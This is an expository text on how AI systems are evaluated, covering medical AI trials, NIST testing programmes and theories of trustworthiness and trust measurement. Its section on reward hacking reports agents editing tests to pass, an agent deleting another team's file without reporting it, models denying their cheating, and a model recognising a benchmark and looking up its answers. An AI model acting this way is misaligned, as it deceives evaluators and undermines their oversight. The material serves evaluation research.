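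Using a system can also change the data that evaluators judge it by. In the study by Wong and colleagues, a patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors had taken a culture and given antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both, which makes the alert more likely to count as correct. But if an alert leads to early treatment that prevents sepsis, the evaluator records a false alarm.

Wong and colleagues recognise that the first effect may have inflated their results. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, and the hospitals had already been getting alerts from the old one, so doctors' habits probably changed little. Running both versions without showing doctors the alerts would have given better evidence, but the hospitals relied on the alerts to care for patients.

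### When people use the system

Google developed a program to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes, from photographs of the retina. In tests, its recall and specificity were above 90%. Beede and colleagues (2020) then studied its use in 11 clinics in Thailand, where nurses took the photographs, often in rooms they couldn't darken properly. The program rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Patients whose images it rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, and slow internet connections delayed results for the others.

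Rejecting a bad photograph is safer than guessing, but accuracy measured on the photographs a program accepts leaves out the ones it rejects. If the program rejects 21% of the photographs from people with the disease and detects the disease in 90% of the rest, it finds only 71% of all cases. The patients whose photographs were rejected can be diagnosed only if they make a second trip.

Chatbots have a different problem, because their information about a patient depends on what the patient types. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

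The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use anything they would normally use at home, mostly internet search. They collected 600 answers per group. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
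| People using a model | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |

The control group did about as well at choosing a course of action as the people using a model, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

The conversations show roughly where the models' advantage disappeared. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of them, so in nearly a third of cases the person had no correct suggestion to use. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the person's first message left out necessary information, though in seven of those the person mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and one was correctly told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

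People also left out relevant conditions when they chose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. People listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their answers, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Part of the drop between conversation and answer comes from listing fewer conditions, since a longer list is more likely to include a relevant one.

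Ordinary benchmarks would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. Simulated patients, played by a language model, did better than real people, and the two sets of results were only weakly correlated.

The participants were imagining an illness, and someone in real pain might describe their symptoms more carefully or give up sooner. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may well ask better questions, but exam scores don't measure that. The 2024 models already identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the full scenario, so almost all the room for improvement was in the conversation.

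### What a randomised trial can measure

AI has helped where people and software divide the work by a fixed rule. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or screening with AI support. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

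*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, describes a trial in which AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening. AI support also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44% without a significant rise in false positives. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published the trial's final results, in which sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it.

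The researchers could calculate recall only by waiting. They counted a cancer as missed if a doctor diagnosed it after a clear screening result and before the next screening:

recall = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + cancers diagnosed before the next screening)

The rate of cancers appearing between screenings, calculated from the published figures, was about 1.8 per 1,000 women in the ordinary group and 1.6 in the AI group. The reported 12% reduction was not statistically significant. AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared before the next screening.

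Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been found before the next screening. Finding them early may still save lives, or some may never have caused harm, in which case those women were treated unnecessarily. The expert panel favours the first explanation because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Results from later screening rounds would be stronger evidence.

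Researchers could not have answered these questions with a test set. If its labels come from past screenings, a cancer that the radiologists missed may be labeled as a healthy case, and a program that detects it is scored as giving a false positive. A test set also doesn't show whether radiologists follow a correct warning, ignore it or look less carefully when the score is low. In a trial, all of this affects the result. Because the women are randomly assigned to one kind of screening or the other, the two groups should otherwise be alike, so a difference too large to be explained by chance is due to the AI-supported procedure as a whole.

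For the same reason, the result doesn't apply to the software alone. A hospital that let the AI read the low-scoring mammograms without a radiologist would be using a procedure the trial did not test. Trials also take years, and software changes in the meantime. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of a mammography program on the same images. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, and the older one to 87.1%. For cancers that appeared between screenings, the shares were 44.5% and 45.0%. So an update can change how many mammograms go to a second radiologist without catching more of the cancers that people miss.

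Early results from large trials can also be inconclusive. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the trial's interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. Detection was 6.1 per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. At that stage the researchers concluded only that detection had not declined.

The difference between MASAI and the chatbot study probably comes at least as much from the design of the work as from the radiologists' expertise. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which even radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI assistance than without it, and worse than the AI alone. In MASAI, the image went straight to the program, and a fixed rule determined how many radiologists read it. The chatbot users had to decide what to tell the model, what to ask and which of its suggestions to believe.

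### When a system passes without doing the task

Suppose a company asks an agent to make a program pass its automatic tests, and the agent edits the tests. The tests pass, but the program is still broken. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines this behaviour, called reward hacking, as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Reward hacking differs from contamination, where the answers leaked into training, because the agent finds the shortcut during the test.

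Cheating is hard to count because a person or an AI grader has to read what the agent did, and both make mistakes. Efroni avoids this by building a detectable shortcut into each task, so that software can record whether the agent took it.

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which lists cheating rates for 20 models. Each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

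| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, but neighbouring models are hard to rank. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. With 25 scenarios, a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would have a rate of 4%, the same as a model that cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. A buyer would want to know which pattern a model showed, since cheating confined to one scenario is much easier to guard against.

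A company also can't use the rates to predict how often an agent will cheat on the company's own tasks, which may offer more shortcuts or fewer. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it has some commercial interest in good relations with the companies it ranks.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability by having a model find a hidden string of characters while staying within set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to cheat on these tests at least some of the time. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less than others, and AISI concludes that the details of training matter a great deal. The true rates of cheating could be higher, because the AI monitor that searched the records may have missed some cases.

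The models did not reliably admit to cheating when AISI asked about their conduct, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. Either way, evaluators can't rely on a model to tell them whether it cheated. AISI's staff read the records by hand before they publish a capability result, and NIST used human reviewers to confirm each case of successful cheating it reported from older benchmark runs.

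Cheating can inflate a score above an agent's real ability. Suppose an agent passes 80 of 100 tasks, and reviewers find that it cheated on 10 of those 80. It solved 70 without cheating and might have solved some of the other 10 if no shortcut had existed, so its ability on these tasks is between 70% and 80%. The cheating also matters to a company that wants to know how the agent will behave, because an agent that takes shortcuts in a test may also take them at work, where nobody may be reading the records.

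### When a model recognises the test

Unlike a mole classifier, a language model can sometimes detect whether its input comes from a test or from real use. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that Anthropic found an example in March 2026 when testing Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions that require web searches. The model sometimes identified which benchmark it was being tested on and then found the benchmark's answers online.

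In that case, recognising the test led directly to cheating, which reviewers could see in the records. A model might also behave more carefully when it thinks it is being evaluated. Nobody would notice anything wrong in the test, because the model would behave well there.

A model may remark that a task looks artificial and then do what it would have done anyway, but recognising a test still weakens the evidence from a good result. Suppose a model gets through 3,000 safety trials without a failure. By the rule of 3/n, its failure rate should be below 0.1%. If it recognised 80% of the trials as tests, and an evaluator can't rule out that it behaved well for that reason, only the other 600 are clear evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. The upper bound then rises to 0.5%.

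If a model recognised every trial as a test, more trials of the same kind would only measure its failure rate in tests more precisely. More realistic tests help, as does comparing test results with records of the model's behaviour after release. That comparison is the more direct check, but it is possible only after people have begun to depend on the model.

Using a test score to predict how a system will behave in real use assumes that it behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. This is safe to assume for a thermometer or a mole classifier that only sorts photographs, but an evaluator has to collect evidence for it when testing agents that can read their surroundings and search the web.

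### Field testing at NIST

Mark Przybocki of NIST says in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that "a single number to characterize the level of performance is often insufficient." ARIA, short for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, tests each application in three ways. Evaluators send it a fixed set of prompts, testers try to make it break its rules, and other testers use it normally.

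*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot with seven applications from five organisations. The applications had to discuss a television series without giving away the plot, plan meals around dietary needs, or plan trips. These tasks are harmless stand-ins for more serious ones. For example, keeping a plot twist secret stands in for protecting private or dangerous information.

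Experts labelled 508 conversations, and the testers filled in questionnaires. NIST combined the answers into a risk score from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. NIST (2025) gives three examples:

| Task | Fixed prompts | Attempts to break the rules | Ordinary use | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Television series | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

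Each row is a different application, and NIST warns against comparing the rows. The fixed prompts made the trip planner and the television application look safer than they were with real users, and made the meal planner look riskier. Each overall score is the worst of the three results, so a good result in one kind of test can't offset a bad one in another.

There were few fixed prompts, though, with only eight for meal planning. Some of those eight were awkward, such as a request for hamburgers and hot dogs for a vegetarian, so the meal planner's high score may reflect difficult prompts more than the absence of real users. Users and experts also disagreed. In ordinary use of the trip planner, the risk score was 1.67 based on users' answers and 3.06 based on experts' labels, perhaps because a traveller can't easily tell that a confident answer about a bus route is wrong. For the television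 application, the users' score was higher, at 5.00 against the experts' 3.58.

ARIA's tasks are too general for a hospital or a bank that wants to test its own system. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), the August draft mentioned earlier, offers them a four-stage method for designing a tailored assessment. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. As in an athletics competition, a system goes through several events, which produce data on the qualities the organisation cares about. For System B, one event might use a fixed set of photographs and another a month of supervised work in two clinics. NIST took comments on the draft until 6 October.

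### Predicting success from a profile of capabilities

Field tests are expensive, and an organisation with hundreds of possible uses for AI can't run one for each. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) try to predict which uses are worth testing. They compare a benchmark score to the share of jumps that a high jumper has cleared. A share of 85% is hard to interpret unless one knows how high the bars were. If she can reliably clear two metres, one can predict that she will fail at three.

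One method measures a benchmark's difficulty by having a language model rate each question on 18 capabilities, such as working memory and understanding other people's beliefs. The ratings run from 0, where the question doesn't need the capability, to 5, a level few people reach. An AI system's results across many rated questions then show the level at which it begins to fail on each capability. Experts wrote the rating scales, which partly answers the objection that one language model is setting the standard for others.

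The researchers profiled six AI systems in this way and asked 410 employees in six fields how important each capability is for their work. They didn't ask the employees about AI, because people know their own jobs well but are poor at guessing what an AI system can do. The profiles and the survey results can also be updated separately, so a new model doesn't require a new survey. The systems' strengths and weaknesses varied more between capabilities than between model families, and different kinds of work needed much the same core capabilities.

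Prunty and colleagues argue that it is more important for a system's failures to be predictable than for its average performance to be high, because a company can plan around predictable failures, like those of the steady agent.

Their method does not yet do all that the high-jump comparison suggests, because the employees rated how important each capability is, not how much of it the job requires. Suppose memory has a weight of 0.7 in some job and spatial understanding 0.3. A system at level 5 in memory and level 1 in spatial understanding has a weighted average of 3.8, and a system at 3.5 in both has 3.5. If the job requires at least level 3 in spatial understanding, the first system will fail despite its higher average. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't account for such minimum levels. They recommend using the scores to choose which tasks to pilot, much as an employer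 uses an aptitude test to draw up a shortlist and still hires on probation.

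## Whether an accurate system is thereby trustworthy

Suppose the health service tests two more programs, System H and System K, on the same 10,000 photographs. Of these, 9,000 show light skin, including 180 melanomas, and 1,000 show dark skin, including 20 melanomas. Each program finds 180 of the 200 melanomas and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless moles in each group. Their accuracy (94.9%), recall (90%) and precision (26.9%) are therefore identical, but they miss different melanomas:

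| | Recall on light skin | Recall on dark skin | Can a patient challenge a result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System H | 162 of 180 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | Yes, a dermatologist reviews the photograph |
| System K | 175 of 180 (97%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | No, the program deletes the photograph and its score at once |

Twenty melanomas are few, so assume that a much larger trial gives the same percentages.

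Most people would hesitate to call System K trustworthy. Breaking its recall down by skin type would reveal one of its faults, but no score on any test set would reveal the other, because it concerns what happens after a mistake. The main positions on trustworthiness differ on whether such faults belong to the program or to the people who make and use it.

### The properties in NIST's framework

In its AI Risk Management Framework, NIST treats trustworthiness as a combination of seven properties:

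| Property | What it means |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | The system meets the requirements of its intended use and keeps doing so under the expected conditions |
| Safe | It does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions |
| Secure and resilient | It withstands attacks and recovers from unexpected events |
| Accountable and transparent | People can get information about the system and its outputs, and someone answers for the results |
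| Explainable and interpretable | People can find out how the system reached an output and what the output means for their purpose |
| Privacy-enhanced | It protects personal data and people's control over their data |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Its makers and users have dealt with harmful bias and discrimination |

NIST's diagram shows "valid and reliable" as the base for the other properties because it is necessary for trustworthiness. It isn't sufficient, and NIST counts accurate but opaque systems as undesirable. On this view, accuracy is evidence for part of one of the seven properties that make a system trustworthy.

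System K arguably falls short even on validity, because validity concerns a specific intended use, and the service intends to screen everyone who accepts its invitation, whatever their skin type. System K also does badly on fairness, and on accountability, because patients often need information about a system before they can seek redress for a wrong result. Equal recall doesn't establish that System H is fair either. NIST points out that a system with balanced predictions may still be inaccessible to people with disabilities, as System H would be if it needed patients to hold still for longer than some of them can.

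The properties can also conflict. System K protects privacy well by deleting every photograph, so nobody can review its results. NIST's examples include having to choose between accuracy and interpretability, and privacy techniques that reduce accuracy when data are scarce.

Protecting privacy can also make unfairness harder to detect. Suppose a maker adds random noise to its published counts, typically about 2 melanomas either way, so that nobody can identify patients from them. The noise changes the published recall by about 1 percentage point on light skin but by 10 on dark skin. The smaller the group, the less an outsider can learn about how the program treats it. NIST says analysis can reveal such a trade-off but can't resolve it, because the answer depends on the values at stake in each setting.

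These seven properties come from NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), which is under revision. In July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the successor, the SI (super intelligence) Risk Management Framework 2.0.

### Combining the properties into one score

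A hospital comparing thirty programs may not want to read seven results for each, so a single trustworthiness score is tempting. The simplest method is a weighted sum. The evaluator scores each property from 0 to 1, chooses weights that add up to 1, and computes:

trustworthiness score = sum over properties of (weight × score)

Suppose the health service uses five of the properties and measures fairness as 1 minus the gap in recall between the two skin types:

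| | Weight | System H | System K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Secure | 0.15 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Private | 0.15 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Fair | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Accountable | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Total | | 0.78 | 0.70 |

With a pass mark of 0.7, System K passes even though it misses three in four melanomas on dark skin and scores zero on accountability. Its security and privacy scores make up the difference. Better encryption does not help a patient whose melanoma the system missed, but in any weighted sum, a gain on one property can cancel a loss on another, at a rate that depends on their weights.

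The ranking also depends on how the service measures fairness. System K's accuracy is 95.0% on light skin and 93.6% on dark skin. If the service uses this gap instead of the gap in recall, System K's fairness score rises from 0.28 to 0.99 and its total rises to 0.81, ahead of System H. Accuracy's usual weakness with rare conditions then affects the composite score in a way readers can't see.

NIST writes that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". Taken literally, this suggests using the lowest score instead of a sum, as NIST's ARIA pilot does with its three kinds of test. System K would then get 0 and System H 0.5. However, a program that scored 0.5 on everything would tie with System H. The rule also equates 0.5 for security with 0.5 for fairness, though nothing makes the two scales comparable. NIST also says that some properties matter less in some settings,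 or don't apply.

A better method is to set a separate threshold for each property that matters, as for recall and false alarms, and use the weighted sum only to rank the programs that meet them all. System K would then fail regardless of its weighted sum. The hospital should still see the separate results, because its patients may need different weights.

Some of the scores will be unreliable in any case. Adel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a report from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, note that one clinician can find a system's explanation sound while another finds the same explanation unacceptable. A score of 0.8 for explainability may therefore depend as much on the clinicians as on the system. Smith, in *Letting Go of the Numbers*, argues that evaluators also need qualitative evidence about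 how people experience a system, because an accuracy score is weak evidence of whether it suits them.

### Trust, reliance and betrayal

All of this assumes that a program can be trustworthy, which many philosophers doubt. Much of their argument goes back to Annette Baier's 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust*, which distinguishes trust from mere reliance. When things go wrong, someone who trusted can feel betrayed, while someone who merely relied can only feel disappointed. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Simion and Kelp, 2023) summarises her account as the view that a reliable person keeps commitments, and a trustworthy person keeps them out of goodwill towards whoever is trusting them.

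Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, illustrates the difference between reliability and trustworthiness with the philosopher Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can rely on him for as long as the sanctions last, but they would be wrong to call him trustworthy.

Ryan tests AI against five conditions for trust. The person who trusts must have confidence in the other party, believe them competent, be vulnerable to what they do, be open to betrayal by them, and expect them to act from the right kind of motive. AI can meet the first three but not the last two, because it feels no goodwill and nobody can sensibly hold it responsible. Some theorists count a rational prediction of good performance as trust, which would require only the first three conditions. Ryan argues that this is just reliance. If it were trust,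 female staff whose employer treats them well only for fear of legal sanctions would have to say that they trust him.

On Ryan's view, a good accuracy score is evidence that a program is reliable, but no score could be evidence that it is trustworthy. System H and System K don't differ in trustworthiness, because neither has any. System K is less reliable for people with dark skin, and the organisations that built and installed it may have betrayed those patients. Ryan worries that calling the program itself trustworthy would help such organisations avoid blame, like a car maker that denies responsibility for a crash because the car was driving itself.

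Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, reply that people talk all the time about trusting a well-maintained car and distrusting a neighbour's old one. Anyone who follows Baier has to explain why so many people are mistaken about their own attitudes. Kelp and Simion also think the question matters in practice, because AI is already better than doctors at diagnosing certain cancers, and patients who don't trust it may refuse to rely on it.

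They also question the argument from betrayal, using an example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley. A colleague brings extra sandwiches to work every day. You may come to rely on them, but if he stops, you can't complain of betrayal, because he never owed you any. So relying on someone may mean expecting that they *will* do something, and trusting them may mean expecting that they *should*. An AI system is built for a purpose, so there are things it should do. On this reading, people could trust it, and it could even betray them.

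This last step is less convincing. A kettle should boil water, but hardly anyone feels betrayed by a broken kettle, so betrayal seems to require more than something failing to do what it should. The reply based on ordinary speech is stronger, but it shows only that people use the word "trust" for machines, not that they mean the same thing by it as when they trust a friend.

In *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023), Song takes a position between the two, arguing that a trustworthy AI needs both reliable technology and trustworthy people around it. Kelp and Simion object that a network can treat a group unjustly even when every person in it means well and every machine in it is reliable. System K could easily be such a case. Its developers used the photographs they had, the managers bought a program with 90% recall, and the nurses followed the rules, but patients with dark skin still went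 home with untreated cancers. Song could rightly answer that a program with 25% recall on dark skin isn't reliable, but someone has to check that group separately to know this, and goodwill alone doesn't ensure that anyone will.

### A record of reliable results

Juan Durán and Jongsma (2021) are more interested in whether a doctor may believe a program's output. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, they hold that a record of reliable results can justify this belief even if nobody can follow how the program reaches its outputs. Medicine often works this way; doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. Accuracy matters far more on this view than on Ryan's, because a long record of correct results is a large part of the reason to believe the next one.

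The difficulty is deciding which record applies to a particular patient. In both groups, 2% of the people tested had melanoma. The table shows how many of those whom each program cleared had it anyway:

| | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| System H | 0.21% | 0.21% |
| System K | 0.06% | 1.59% |

Clearance by System K is very reassuring for a patient with light skin but means very little for a patient with dark skin, whose risk falls only from 2% to about 1.6%. Yet because melanoma is rare, the system is still right about 98.4% of the patients with dark skin whom it clears, which makes it seem accurate.

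Durán and Jongsma could accept all this and say that the doctor should use the record for patients with dark skin. But that record exists only because somebody noted patients' skin type. If the program failed on some kind of mole that nobody had thought to track separately, its overall record would not show it. Knowing how a program works can suggest where to look for such failures. Developers who knew that System K relied on the contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin would have expected trouble with dark skin before they tested it. This is probably the best reason to care about opacity even when the results are good. However, explanations of neural networks can be wrong too, and more thorough testing might find the same faults.

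The view also does little to address the missing right of appeal, and it isn't meant to. Durán and Jongsma accept that justified belief in a result doesn't by itself justify a doctor in acting on it, and that ethical concerns remain. A patient with light skin has good reason to believe System K's result, but she can still object that the service gives her no way to question it.

### Contracts and functions

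*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) defines trustworthiness relative to a contract, meaning some behaviour that a person expects of a system, rather than in general. A person trusts the system to keep the contract, and the system is trustworthy with respect to that contract if it can keep it. One contract might be to find at least 85% of melanomas overall, another to find at least 85% on each skin type, and a third to keep results open to review. System H keeps all three, and System K keeps only the first.

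An accuracy score is evidence only that the system will keep a contract about the share of correct outputs on cases like those in the test. For trust to be warranted, Jacovi and colleagues also require that it come from the system's actual ability to keep the contract. A doctor who trusts System H because she likes its logo has unwarranted trust, even though the system will keep the contract.

But a maker can choose a contract that is easy to meet. If System K's maker promises only 85% recall overall, the program meets the contract, yet the patients it fails had no part in writing that contract. The account can describe what those patients expected, but it doesn't explain why the maker should have met that expectation.

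Simion and Kelp raise a similar problem for Hawley's theory that being trustworthy means leaving no commitment unfulfilled. If an AI's commitments come from its design, a cancer program whose design omits the simplest tumours would count as trustworthy, because it does everything it is committed to do. A self-driving car that rejected every destination would also count as trustworthy, because it would have no commitments to break.

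Kelp and Simion's own theory is that to be trustworthy is to be disposed to fulfil one's obligations, and that an AI's obligations come from its function. They compare this to a heart. Its function is to pump blood, so it should beat at a certain rate, and if it doesn't, it is malfunctioning, even though it has made no promises and has no goodwill. Likewise, a melanoma program should recognise melanomas, and the stronger its disposition to do so, the more trustworthy it is for that task. Whether it is trustworthy overall depends on which tasks matter in the context and how well it has to do each one.

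Simion and Kelp think that this also explains lists like NIST's, which they criticise for including some properties and not others without explanation. A program that advises doctors may have to explain its reasoning to fulfil its function, while a spam filter may not.

Accuracy is then direct evidence of trustworthiness, but only for one task and under normal conditions. Kelp and Simion add the second limit because a satnav that nobody has installed in a car isn't failing in its obligations. This limit could also give System K's maker an excuse. If "normal conditions" means conditions like those in the training photographs, and these showed mostly light skin, the program is not at fault. Simion and Kelp would probably reject this excuse, since they hold that a cancer program should recognise simple tumours whatever its designers intended. On that reading, System K is less trustworthy than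 System H for screening the public.

The most serious objection to the theory is that a system's function can be bad. Critics point to YouTube's recommender system, whose function is to keep people watching. It could fulfil that function perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories, and the theory seems to imply that it would then be perfectly trustworthy. Kelp and Simion answer that it is trustworthy only when it comes to keeping people watching, which is the right result. This answer works for that narrow claim, but people who call the recommender untrustworthy mean that it shouldn't spread conspiracy theories, and that obligation doesn't come from its function.

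The missing right of appeal in System K is a similar case. Sorting photographs of moles doesn't require a program to let patients challenge the result, but the role the program takes over might. If patients could ask for a second opinion when a dermatologist cleared them, they should still be able to ask when a program does. But System K can't arrange a second opinion, and the health service can. Ryan therefore seems to be right that people are responsible for this fault, whereas the failure on dark skin is also a fault in the program.

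## Measuring whether people trust a system to the right degree

System K works much better on light skin than on dark skin. To find out whether patients' trust in it differs accordingly, a researcher can use questionnaires to measure their trust or observe their behaviour to measure their reliance. Physiological signs such as heart rate are a third possibility, but Visser and colleagues found only one study that used them.

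### Trust questionnaires

The most widely used trust scale is a list of 12 statements about automated machines that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven express trust, such as being confident in the system, and five express distrust, such as finding it deceptive. Jian and colleagues found a correlation of about −0.95 between trust and distrust ratings, so they treated the two as opposite ends of one continuum. Many researchers therefore reverse the distrust ratings, so that a 6 becomes a 2, and average all 12.

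Scharowski and colleagues tested whether this is justified for AI. They showed 1,485 people in the United States a video of a chatbot and a video of a self-driving car. Each person saw one system work well and the other fail. The failing chatbot stated that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the failing car did not seem to slow down for a pedestrian.

The scale clearly separated the working chatbot, which averaged 4.57 for trust and 2.31 for distrust, from the failing one, which averaged 2.00 for trust and 4.81 for distrust. But a statistical model in which a single attitude explained all 12 ratings fitted the data poorly. A model that treated trust and distrust as separate attitudes fitted better, though it still missed one of the usual standards for a good fit. The correlation between trust and distrust was −0.70, well short of the −1 expected if they were exact opposites.

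Combining the ratings can therefore hide differences between people. Someone who loves a chatbot's poems but checks every reference it gives might rate all the trust statements 6 and all the distrust statements 6. Someone who has never used a chatbot might rate them all 2. Their combined scores are 4.3 and 3.7, both close to the midpoint, although the first person has strong views and the second has none. Scharowski and colleagues recommend reporting trust and distrust separately.

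The evidence for two dimensions isn't conclusive. All the distrust statements are negative, and people sometimes misread or skip negative statements, which can produce a second dimension by itself. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this. A scale that also included negative statements about trust, such as "I lack confidence in the AI", might help to show whether the second dimension reflects distrust or just the negative wording.

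Newer scales often start from the qualities in Mayer and colleagues' account of trust between people. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) used an eleven-item Trust in AI Scale that covers benevolence, integrity and competence. Its measures of benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.97, so it combined them as "human-like trust" and kept competence separate as "functionality trust". Ventura, Katzke and colleagues' study of explainable AI (XAI), *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), used a different Trust in AI Scale, with 30 items in six groups. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) added warmth and emotional understanding to its list of possible questions. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) started from 63 items in older scales, some of them about trust between people.

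Scores from these scales are not interchangeable. Scharowski and colleagues also point out that some trust questionnaires measure perceived trustworthiness rather than trust, since their questions are about whether a system is capable or well-meaning. Dr Adler, who thinks well of the mole program but is unwilling to depend on it, would score high on these. Other researchers write their own questions, and Visser and colleagues warn that nobody has checked what these measure. Some studies use a single question, which amounts to asking people whether they trusted the system.

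### Agreement, switching and a worked example

The simplest behavioural measure is the agreement rate, the share of decisions in which a person's final answer matches the system's. The switch rate is how often people who first disagreed with the system change to its answer. For numerical estimates, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the weight of advice, which measures how far people move toward the system's answer:

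weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (system's estimate − first estimate)

If a doctor puts the risk of melanoma at 20%, sees the program's figure of 60% and settles on 30%, the doctor has given the advice a weight of 0.25, having moved 10 of the 40 percentage points between the two estimates.

None of these measures takes into account whether the system was right. Suppose a program classifies 100 moles and is right about 80. Dr Costa, who is always in a hurry, follows it every time. Her colleague Dr Dahl follows 70 of the right answers and 5 of the wrong ones, and sends the other 25 moles for biopsy. Assume that a biopsy always leads to the right decision:

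| | Dr Costa | Dr Dahl |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the program | 100 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
| Follows right answers | 80 of 80 (100%) | 70 of 80 (87.5%) |
| Follows wrong answers (over-reliance) | 20 of 20 (100%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Rejects right answers (under-reliance) | 0 of 80 (0%) | 10 of 80 (12.5%) |
| Right final decisions | 80 | 70 + 25 = 95 |

The agreement rate alone would show only that Dr Costa relies on the program more. Even an agreement rate that matched the program's accuracy would not show that she trusts it to the right degree. If a doctor followed an 80% accurate program on 80 of 100 moles, chosen at random, she would on average follow 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones. Her agreement rate would match the program's accuracy even if she had no idea when it was wrong.

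Dr Dahl's advantage depends on what happens when she rejects an answer. If she uses her own judgement instead of a biopsy, and a share q of those 25 decisions is right, then:

final accuracy = (70 + 25q) / 100

Her accuracy is above 80% only if q is above 40%. If the only possible answers are "melanoma" and "harmless", rejecting an answer means choosing the other one. She then gets 10 cases wrong by rejecting right answers and 15 cases right by rejecting wrong ones, so her accuracy is 85%.

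If the program chooses among several skin conditions, Dr Dahl can reject a wrong diagnosis and replace it with another wrong one. Suppose she finds the right diagnosis for only 5 of those 15 patients. Her accuracy falls to 75%, below Dr Costa's, even though she still notices most of the program's mistakes. Final accuracy therefore depends on both noticing the program's mistakes and correcting them.

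### What people would have decided alone

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that used objective measures of appropriate reliance. Thirteen measured over-reliance and only eight measured under-reliance. The traditional way of counting over-reliance includes every case in which a person ends up with the system's wrong answer, even if they had already chosen it themselves. A newer approach, from 2023, counts only the cases in which the person's first decision and the advice differ in correctness:

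| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
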